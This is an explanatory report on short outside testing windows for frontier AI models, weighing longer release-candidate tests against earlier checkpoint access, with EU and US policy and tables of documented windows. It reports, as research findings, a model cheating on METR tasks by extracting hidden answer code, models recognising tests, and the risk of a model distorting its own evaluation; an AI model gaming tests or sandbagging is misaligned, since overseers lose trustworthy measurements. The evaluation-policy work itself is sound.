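# Earlier checkpoint access and post-release testing as answers to short pre-launch testing windows for AI models

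## How short the testing windows are and what that prevents

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, often let outside organisations test a new model before release. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or planning a biological attack, for weak safeguards, and for signs that the model deceives the people it works for. Some testers are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI in the cases described here. Others are private: METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research tests for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio studies biological risk.

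These testers have often had a model for about a week before its launch, and sometimes less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. To address the shortage of time, a company could give outsiders longer with the finished model, or give them checkpoints, which are saved versions from earlier in training. It could also bring evaluators inside the company for weeks or months, or schedule tests for set stages and levels of ability. Testers could also continue after release. How much each option would help depends on when in a model's development testers start and what they have to leave out when time is short.

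### From training to launch

Development starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the kind of answer it wants. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the feedback behind those rewards came from both people and other AI models.

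Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 during development. Some had gone through safety training, and others were helpful-only models, which comply with requests instead of refusing them and so let testers see what the model can do. Some checkpoints did better on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, and others did better on hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic counted the best score any of them reached.

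The developer then adds safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one. A probe reads the model's internal activity and flags traffic that looks related to hacking, and a separate classifier model helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model answers the flagged requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but the Mythos version has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users.

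By the time a company has a release candidate, the version it means to launch, other people may already be using the model. Staff try it in their own work, and customers may get it early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release. Internal use carries its own risks, and for GPT-6 Astra OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The launch may also come in steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026 before opening it more widely.

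Outside testers usually get access near the end of development, to a late checkpoint or the release candidate itself. They have from the day that model is ready to test until the day it launches. The start of that period is hard to schedule because a training run can fail, or a round of post-training can leave a fault that the developer wants to train away. The launch date is harder to move once customers and sales staff are counting on it. If a company plans two weeks of outside testing and post-training overruns by eight days, the testers have six days left unless the launch is also delayed.

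Charnock and colleagues write that short windows appeal to developers partly because they help them meet release deadlines. But companies rarely publish their training schedules, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a window was planned to be short or was cut short because training overran.

Short timelines also affect the developer's own testing. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating the same model. A model with bad aims could use that access to distort its own test results. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant for this model but expected the problem to grow.

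### The windows on record

An access window runs from a tester's first access to a model until the model's release, but published documents more often give the length of the access or of the testing, which can be much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked the results. The first four rows below are based on passages quoted in that list, and the other three on documents from Anthropic and SecureBio.

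| Model and launch | Tester | Stated time | First access or start of testing to launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | under a week | 7 days | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 11 days | miclchen |
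| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | not stated | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 21 days | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | not stated | Anthropic |

The longest time stated in the table is the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1, which is half the European norm. METR had longer with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before launch, apparently the longest documented window for a recent model.

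Many testing windows are never made public, so these rows shouldn't be treated as an industry average. METR (2026) described in detail its access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which included the final checkpoint, a version without refusals and the model's raw reasoning text, but gave no dates. The undisclosed windows could be longer or shorter than the ones on record.

Evaluators can spend much less time testing a model than the length of their access suggests. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, and miclchen could document "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days. It ran automated tests, and three of its biologists spent a combined total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. SecureBio's access also ended two weeks before the launch, which may have been useful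 because a developer has no time to fix problems found on the eve of a launch.

### The steps of an evaluation, and which ones go first

A tester first sets up access: accounts, security arrangements and, if the developer agrees, a version of the model with its filters switched off. The tester then prepares the tasks and a way to score them. The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model to show its full ability by trying different prompts, giving it tools or training it further. The main runs make sense only after that, and the tester repeats them because a model may fail a task once and pass it the next time. Somebody has to read the transcripts to see how the model got its results. Finally, the tester writes a report, checks it internally and often shows it to the developer before publication.

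Testers can do some of this work before the model arrives. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes writing tasks, scoring rules and even draft reports in advance, so that staff can begin at once. AISI can only partly prepare elicitation, because the best prompts and tools depend on the model. It settles the procedure beforehand and leaves the final prompts and settings open.

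The institute sorted its tests into three tiers:

- Light tests are automatic. They take a few days to run, but one to two weeks from start to finish once quality checks and reporting are included.
- Standard tests add elicitation by hand, new lines of attack and some work by outside experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests bring in full expert red-teaming, and sometimes studies that compare people working with the model to people working without it. They can take several weeks.

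A worrying result in one tier is supposed to trigger the next. AISI called the scheme a work in progress, and its durations are now old, but they still suggest that an eight-day window leaves time for light tests and perhaps a hurried standard test, but hardly any for the follow-up that a surprising result might call for. The comparison studies are slow however well the testers prepare. In one of Anthropic's own trials with Opus 4.6, experts had three days just to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, which is as long as AISI's entire test of that model.

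Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build bespoke scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) or re-run tests that failed. They are left with ready-made tests and basic prompting, which can catch obvious weaknesses. The most likely error is then a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Testers can also make the opposite error, since they may overstate a surprising result that they have no time to repeat. The argument is based on evaluators' accounts of their own work, not on an experiment that tested one model both quickly and slowly, so it indicates that short windows weaken testing but not by how much.

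Testers may be tempted to skimp on reading transcripts because they already have the scores by then. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how misleading unchecked scores could be. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A tester who never checked how the model earned its scores would have reported the highest estimate, which is more than twenty times the figure under METR's usual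 rule.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the assessment that Apollo did not give

Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but in many of them the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, which matters because good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

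Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, and that these would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. Apollo co-wrote a summary, published by Anthropic, which states that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

AISI had three working days and did report results on an early checkpoint. It had scenarios ready that gave the model a chance to sabotage AI safety research, and it found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 remarked on being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% of interactions against 11.0%), but was better at identifying which of two conversations was an evaluation (80% correct against 72%). AISI cautioned that this complicated its findings and that it had tried a limited number of scenarios.

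Oddly, Apollo saw a great deal of verbalized evaluation awareness, while AISI saw very little. Different scenarios or checkpoints could explain this, but the model launched twelve days after Apollo first got access, which made it difficult to investigate before release.

The case is good evidence that a short window can leave an expert tester with nothing to report, but weaker evidence that a few more days would have helped. Apollo lacked a method as well as time, and nobody knows whether even 20 business days would have been enough to develop one.

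### Realism and leverage

Realism and leverage are two useful measures for comparing the remedies. Realism is how closely the tested model and the test conditions match what users will have. Leverage is a tester's power, legal or practical, to change, delay or stop a launch. More realism tends to mean less leverage, because the closer a model is to its final form, the less time is left to act on the results.

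SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 is an example of testing with limited realism. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the test, which let SecureBio probe the model's knowledge more deeply. The checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than the older GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of the filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how reliably GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests from ordinary users.

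AISI's dealings with Anthropic show how a tester loses leverage when it has no access before release. In earlier rounds of testing, AISI looked for ways around the safeguards on Claude models, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. If AISI gets the model later, it may still find faults that Anthropic can fix, but it can no longer affect whether the model launched or in what state.

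## The case for a longer test of the finished model

The most direct answer to a short testing window is to give outside testers more time with the same model. Those who now get about a week with the release candidate would get about four weeks.

That time is worth spending on the release candidate because only this version has the final training and safeguards. A tester can use a helpful-only checkpoint to measure how much a model can help with making a toxin. But to learn whether someone with an ordinary account could get the same help, the tester has to attack the refusals, filters and monitoring that users will face, which the developer may not finish until shortly before launch. If the tester finds a way through the filters before launch, the developer can still repair them or postpone the release.

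Four weeks would give testers time to repeat a surprising result or bring in experts, since a standard test takes up to two weeks by UK AISI's published durations. Repairs also need time. A fix changes the model, so the tester should repeat at least the affected tests on the new version. If a developer schedules four weeks of testing and a launch the next day, a fault found in the fourth week will go out unrepaired, go out with an untested repair, or delay the launch.

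### The European figure of 20 business days

The best-known standard for testing time is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, and a company can sign only part of the code, as xAI did by signing this chapter alone (European Commission, 2025).

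Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

This is looser than a flat minimum. The 20 days cover preparation as well as testing, so a company could argue that an evaluator who spent ten days preparing and ten days with the model had received the full period. The passage also sets no separate minimum for the release candidate. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, and they might divide the 20 days between the two. But signatories have to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and if they rely on safeguards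 to call the risk acceptable, they have to test those safeguards against people trying to defeat them. That testing would be hard to do without something close to the finished product.

Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally engage. A company can skip the outside evaluation under two exemptions. The first applies if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The second applies if the company searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exemption should rarely help a developer whose new model is clearly more capable than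 its last, which is when a longer test matters most.

AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same figure of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a set of "minimum operating conditions". These conditions also include enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing.

### The American period of up to 30 days

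President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave US officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days. A May draft had allowed 90 days for the examination, according to CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.

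Accounts differ on what comes at the end of the 30 days. The order places the access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes 30 days before release to the public, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also refers to previews before public release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing the government for the framework's text, interprets the clause more strictly. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes up to 30 days of exclusive government access before a developer could give the model to anyone else.

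The order does not define "other trusted partners", as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. It does list strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure among the purposes of their early access. If partners receive a model weeks before the public does, the government's 30 days end well before the public launch, and testing could continue while only the partners have the model. If a developer releases the model to partners and the public on the same day, the readings have the same effect.

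Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, so the European and American figures are almost identical, but the European figure is the minimum that is usually appropriate, while the American one is the maximum that the order provides for. A developer that gave the government three days would still be within the order's wording. The order also doesn't specify that the government should get the release candidate.

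The order outlines how models enter the framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead work on classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies, and Latham & Watkins advises companies with strong cyber models to expect to ask, since they can't see the benchmarks. If the model qualifies, the developer can offer access and help choose the trusted partners. All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

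The American threshold concerns cyber capabilities only. The European chapter names four risks that signatories must consider: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of human control, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the American definition, at least as the order describes it.

#### The unpublished text

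The framework might answer some of these questions, but the government has not released it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had met its deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would learn the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, in a letter reported by Semafor.

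Protect Democracy had already requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and it sued on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list of the withheld records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. One of the legal grounds for withholding was the exemption for classified national-security information. That is hard to reconcile with an August remark, quoted in the complaint, in which a White House official defended keeping the framework from the public even though it was unclassified.

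Another 28 of the records are messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before its release. So the government was already clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The list does not show how long the government itself had any of these models. As of early December 2026, the administration had still not published the text. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports new White House deadlines for outside auditors and internal controls, but these are part of a separate voluntary accord from September.

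It's also unclear whether the government has the staff to make good use of 30 days. CISA has lost a third of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An evaluation team needs staff, computing power and engineering support as well as time, according to the European chapter. An understaffed team might learn little more in four weeks than in one.

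### What a delay costs

The main objection to a longer test is its cost. A developer has already paid to train the model and cannot sell it during the wait. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer has to assign staff to oversee a longer evaluation. CNN's industry sources said many AI companies wanted a shorter review than the 90-day one in the May draft because models develop so fast. Protect Democracy says in its complaint that leading developers had been releasing frontier models every few weeks or months. At that pace, a model could be out of date by the end of a 90-day review.

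Competition makes the objection stronger. If one company waits four weeks and its rival does not, the rival can win customers with a model that outsiders have tested less thoroughly. Governments have the same worry about rival countries. Trump called off a first signing of the order on 21 May and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead [in AI]" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

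The framework may let some rivals launch immediately. In a court filing, Protect Democracy (2026) cites reporting that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would be an odd gap for safety, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

There are good replies to the part of the objection about the burden on a single company. Moving from one week of outside testing to four would delay a launch by about three weeks. These delays need not add up from one model to the next, because the developer can train the next model while testers work on the current one. Much of the wait can overlap with work the developer has to do anyway, such as its own tests and trials with early customers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards such as AEF-1 would save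 both sides time in negotiating terms, and that a dedicated liaison would ease the load on the developer's staff.

These savings depend on planning, so they do little for a company whose training has overrun.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence for a longer test. If a company accepts a week of testing, it finds a week worthwhile, but a fourth week could have greater drawbacks and reveal less about the model.

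The competitive part of the objection is harder to answer, because no company can remove the pressure from rivals on its own. The usual reply is to propose a rule that makes every company wait, so that none loses ground by doing so. Neither existing figure applies to every company, since the European code covers only those that sign it and the American framework only those that volunteer. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Such a law could remove the pressure among American companies, but it would do less about pressure from developers abroad.

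The strength of the objection therefore depends a lot on how long the delay is and who else has to wait. A planned three-week extension looks manageable for a company that releases a major model every few months, especially if its closest rivals do the same. A 90-day extension would be a much bigger sacrifice if rivals were free to launch in the meantime.

### Whether any developer has met the figure

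OpenAI has come closest on the public record. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, or 20 business days, but it may not have spent all of that time testing or had the finished version throughout. The next-longest access on record is apparently the ten business days METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

No developer has publicly documented giving an outside tester 20 business days with a release candidate, though some may have done so privately.

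A short outside test does not by itself prove that a signatory broke the European code. The 20 days are an example, some of them can go to preparation, and exemptions apply. The code's rule on time also covers a developer's own evaluation teams, which can start earlier and may well have had their 20 days. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, can check this better than the public can, because signatories must report to it how they assessed each model.

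## The case for giving testers earlier checkpoints

Outside testers could also start early if developers gave them checkpoints while the model was still in training. They would do the slow work on an unfinished version and run a short retest once the release candidate was ready. The best argument for this is that the extra weeks of testing come before training ends, so they needn't delay the launch.

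### What the developer shares

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so they have many to choose from. A checkpoint from pre-training can continue a piece of text, but it is poor at following instructions and using tools, which many tests of dangerous ability require. A tester could use it to estimate what the model knows, but little else. A checkpoint from partway through post-training can attempt the full range of tasks, though the model's skills may still be improving. A near-final checkpoint may differ from the release candidate only by a last round of training or a bug fix.

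Testers usually access a checkpoint through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to the developer's servers and returns the model's answers. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the developer.

Developers can give testers the same checkpoint in several forms. In November 2025 OpenAI gave METR ordinary access to a checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and a day later added a version with visible reasoning. That version lacked "zero data retention", under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers, so testers who want to keep their tasks secret may hesitate to use it much. METR examined the visible reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose. It said it hoped to examine the reasoning from all its main runs in future.

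A helpful-only version can matter even more. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the filters around the model, but the model was still trained to refuse. It refused so many steps of a protein-design exercise that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the rest. For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, its name for helpful-only. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate refused outright to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The railfree version set a new record on the same task, although its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. Testing only the launch candidate would have shown SecureBio that the model refused the task, but not how well it could do it.

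### What the tester prepares

An early checkpoint lets testers look for broken tasks weeks before the release candidate exists. Some faults only show up when a capable model makes a serious attempt. METR read many of the failed attempts by the early GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint and found that some failures were caused by the test, because a few tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model did not have. When METR left out the seven problem tasks it identified, its estimate of the final model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is biased upwards, because it had looked for faults only where the model failed. The change did not affect METR's conclusion that the risk was low.

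The tester's software also has to work with the new model. The interface that METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not return several candidate answers to one request, so METR's software used more tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) for each step. METR raised its limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had allowed. Discovering a problem like this on the first day of a one-week window would leave less time for testing.

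Elicitation probably benefits most from an early start. METR tested whether OpenAI's Codex scaffold would get better performance from the model than METR's standard one. The Codex scaffold seemed to do considerably worse, with an estimated time horizon below an hour, but the comparison was rough because METR could not run both scaffolds on the same tasks during the assessment. With a few more weeks, a tester could finish that comparison and try other prompts, tools and token limits.

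Once the tester has chosen the best setup, it records the checkpoint's score as a baseline, then retests by running the same tasks with the same settings on the release candidate. Suppose the checkpoint succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts (40%) and the release candidate succeeds in 88 (44%). If the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points, so a four-point rise is not good evidence that the model changed. A rise to 120 successes (60%) would be well outside the margin, and the tester would have to investigate it in the remaining days. Halving the margin requires four times as many attempts, so a quick retest can catch a large jump in ability but may miss a moderate one.

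### An example calendar

In this hypothetical schedule, a developer shares a checkpoint six weeks before launch and the release candidate one week before. One tester receives both versions, and another receives only the release candidate.

| Weeks before launch | Tester with the early checkpoint | Tester without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sets up access and runs every task once | Writes tasks and tries them on older models |
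| 5 | Reads failed attempts and repairs broken tasks | Continues with older models |
| 4 | Tries different prompts, tools and token limits | Continues with older models |
| 3 | Repeats surprising results and brings in experts | Drafts the parts of the report that need no results |
| 2 | Fixes the settings, records the baseline and drafts the report | Waits |
| 1 | Reruns the fixed tests, looks into any changes and attacks the safeguards | Sets up access, runs ready-made tests with basic prompts, reads some transcripts and writes the report |

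The tester with both the earlier checkpoint and the final model has 30 business days with some form of the model, while the tester with only the final model has five. The second tester can still prepare its tasks in advance, as AISI does, but has to leave most of the elicitation until the last week.

The early start also protects testing time against delays in training. If the release candidate arrives three days late and the launch date doesn't change, the tester without the checkpoint loses 60% of its time with the model. The tester with the checkpoint loses 10% and can probably still complete the rerun in the two days left.

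This plan helps least with testing safeguards, because the developer may still be building them when testers get the checkpoint. Most of the work of attacking them then stays in the final week. SecureBio ran its safeguard test of GPT-5.6 Sol only after the model's limited release. The plan also depends on the release candidate resembling the checkpoint closely enough for the testers' preparation to carry over.

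### Who has received checkpoints

Several developers have shared checkpoints, but few as early as in the invented calendar. Most of the dates below come from miclchen's AI-assisted list, and the launch date for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

| Model and launch | Developer | Tester | Versions shared | First checkpoint to launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
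| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Google | outside testing groups | one checkpoint, for "a number of weeks" | not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | outside red-teamers | snapshots from different stages of training | about 10 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | METR | a first checkpoint on 10 July | 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | AISI | an early snapshot | 7 days | miclchen |
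| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | OpenAI | METR | two checkpoints, the later one final | 15 days | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Apollo Research | two early checkpoints | 12 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | SecureBio | two checkpoints | 21 days | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited release) | OpenAI | SecureBio | several checkpoints, including the launch candidate and a railfree version | not stated | SecureBio |

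GPT-4o has the earliest documented start in the table. From early March 2024, OpenAI's red-teamers had access to snapshots from various points in training and safety work. The programme continued until late June, about six weeks after launch. The ten weeks cover the whole programme before launch, and individual testers may have had the model for less time.

With GPT-5, METR had 22 days between receiving the first checkpoint and giving its preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI launched the model six days later. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), besides scoring tasks, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions whose answers could reveal whether the results were misleading.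 OpenAI's staff had to write those answers, which is another reason to begin well before launch. Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, also spent several weeks testing multiple GPT-5 checkpoints, but it is hardly independent because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation was much more hurried. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the newer one was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. The model launched on 19 November.

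METR got the early checkpoint only three days before the final version. It still helped, because METR had already used it to study failed attempts and to run three of its five trials on each of two very long tasks. But METR had most of its tasks and software from testing earlier models, which probably did more than those three days to make the late rerun possible. The bug also shows a drawback of working with unfinished models, since a tester may spend days measuring a fault that the developer is about to fix.

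SecureBio ran its knowledge benchmarks on the more recent of its two GPT-5.5 checkpoints and its open-ended conversations with both. It did all of this in the same eight days, so the older checkpoint let it compare the two versions but not start testing earlier.

#### Government testers in 2026

AISI has had access to at least two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported on one after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint on two simulated company networks. The checkpoint completed a full attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and on the other in 3 of 10. No model had completed a full attack on the second network before.

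AISI concluded that its estimates can change considerably when it tests a later version of the same model. This is a good reason to retest the release candidate, however thorough the work on an earlier checkpoint was. It is weaker evidence that early access gives testers more time before a launch, because the newer results came after Anthropic had announced the model.

The record for the US centre is less detailed. The centre, then still called CAISI, had one week to test Opus 4.6, but the version it tested is not given in miclchen's entry.

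#### Which developers cooperate

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluation reports up to September 2026 and marks those produced in partnership with a developer. All twelve partnership reports are about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three reports without company involvement are about models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. A partnership doesn't always mean access before launch, since METR published its GPT-4o report about three months after the model's release. But a tester needs the developer's cooperation to get an unreleased checkpoint, and only two companies have cooperated with METR repeatedly.

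METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, although companies provide free access and tokens. It cannot compel a developer to share.

### How early is early enough

"Early" often describes how finished the model is rather than when testers receive it. The Sonnet 4.5 snapshot was early in that sense, but AISI received it a week before launch. Anthropic said that round of testing was done on "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". A checkpoint that arrives a few days before the release candidate lets testers set up accounts and find the worst bugs, but it leaves no time for new methods or long studies with human participants.

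The most demanding tests take several weeks, according to AISI's published durations. Testers would therefore need a checkpoint at least a month before launch to run them. Of the dated cases in the table, only GPT-4o and GPT-5 come close to that lead time.

Testers care about which version they get as well as how early they get it. SecureBio's published principles call for snapshots "as close to their deployment configuration as possible", including tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, along with versions that have neither filters nor safety training. A checkpoint from two months before launch may lack most of those tools, settings and safeguards.

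A developer could satisfy both wishes by sharing two or three checkpoints in sequence. The tester would build its methods on the oldest, update the baseline on a newer one and finish with the release candidate. Each extra version requires another round of runs from the tester and another model for the developer to host. But the tester would also see whether the scores were still climbing, which it couldn't learn from a single checkpoint.

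Even a long test meant for the finished model is a test of an earlier checkpoint if the developer keeps training during it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during a 20-day window before release. A developer that plans for a retest at least acknowledges that the tested model may differ from the released one.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues also propose a common vocabulary for how much a developer shares. They divide access into three levels:

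- **AL1 (black-box):** The tester can send prompts and read the answers. The developer also provides checkpoints, helpful-only versions and raw reasoning, lets the tester switch off filters, and shares basic information such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards. The tester has at least 20 business days. This level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2 (grey-box):** The tester can also train the model further on its own data, see the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of its answer, and see how the filters responded. The developer explains its own test methods in detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
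- **AL3 (white-box):** The tester can inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and receives a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use them. This level might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model.

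Checkpoints are in the lowest level because the levels measure how far a tester can see inside a model, not how finished it is or how dangerous its answers might be. Testers can learn a lot at this level, but Charnock and colleagues warn that prompts alone can't cover all possible inputs and have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Access to probabilities would help even in a short window, because testers would need fewer samples for a precise result.

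They read the European code of practice as probably requiring AL1 as a minimum, including checkpoints. They reason from the code's rules on monitoring after release, under which outside evaluators should get the versions with the fewest safeguards, with their reasoning visible. They argue that sharing these before release would carry similar costs and risks. This is a fair argument for sharing helpful-only versions and visible reasoning, but a much weaker one for sharing checkpoints from weeks earlier in training, because nobody needs those to monitor a released model.

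### The security objection

The main objection to early access is that it could leak a company's most valuable property. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and a competitor could learn from technical details. Even knowing that a checkpoint exists reveals something about an unannounced product. Unfinished models may also have fewer safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack.

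A tester who reaches a checkpoint through an API can't leak its weights, because the tester never receives them. In February 2023, by contrast, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model itself without restricting access to the underlying files, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case as an example of accidental exposure.

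Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, set out a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. Three of its rows are especially relevant to checkpoints:

| Type of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its permitted period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | medium | high | low | medium |
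| Reading the model's internals | high | medium | high | not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | medium | high | medium | high |

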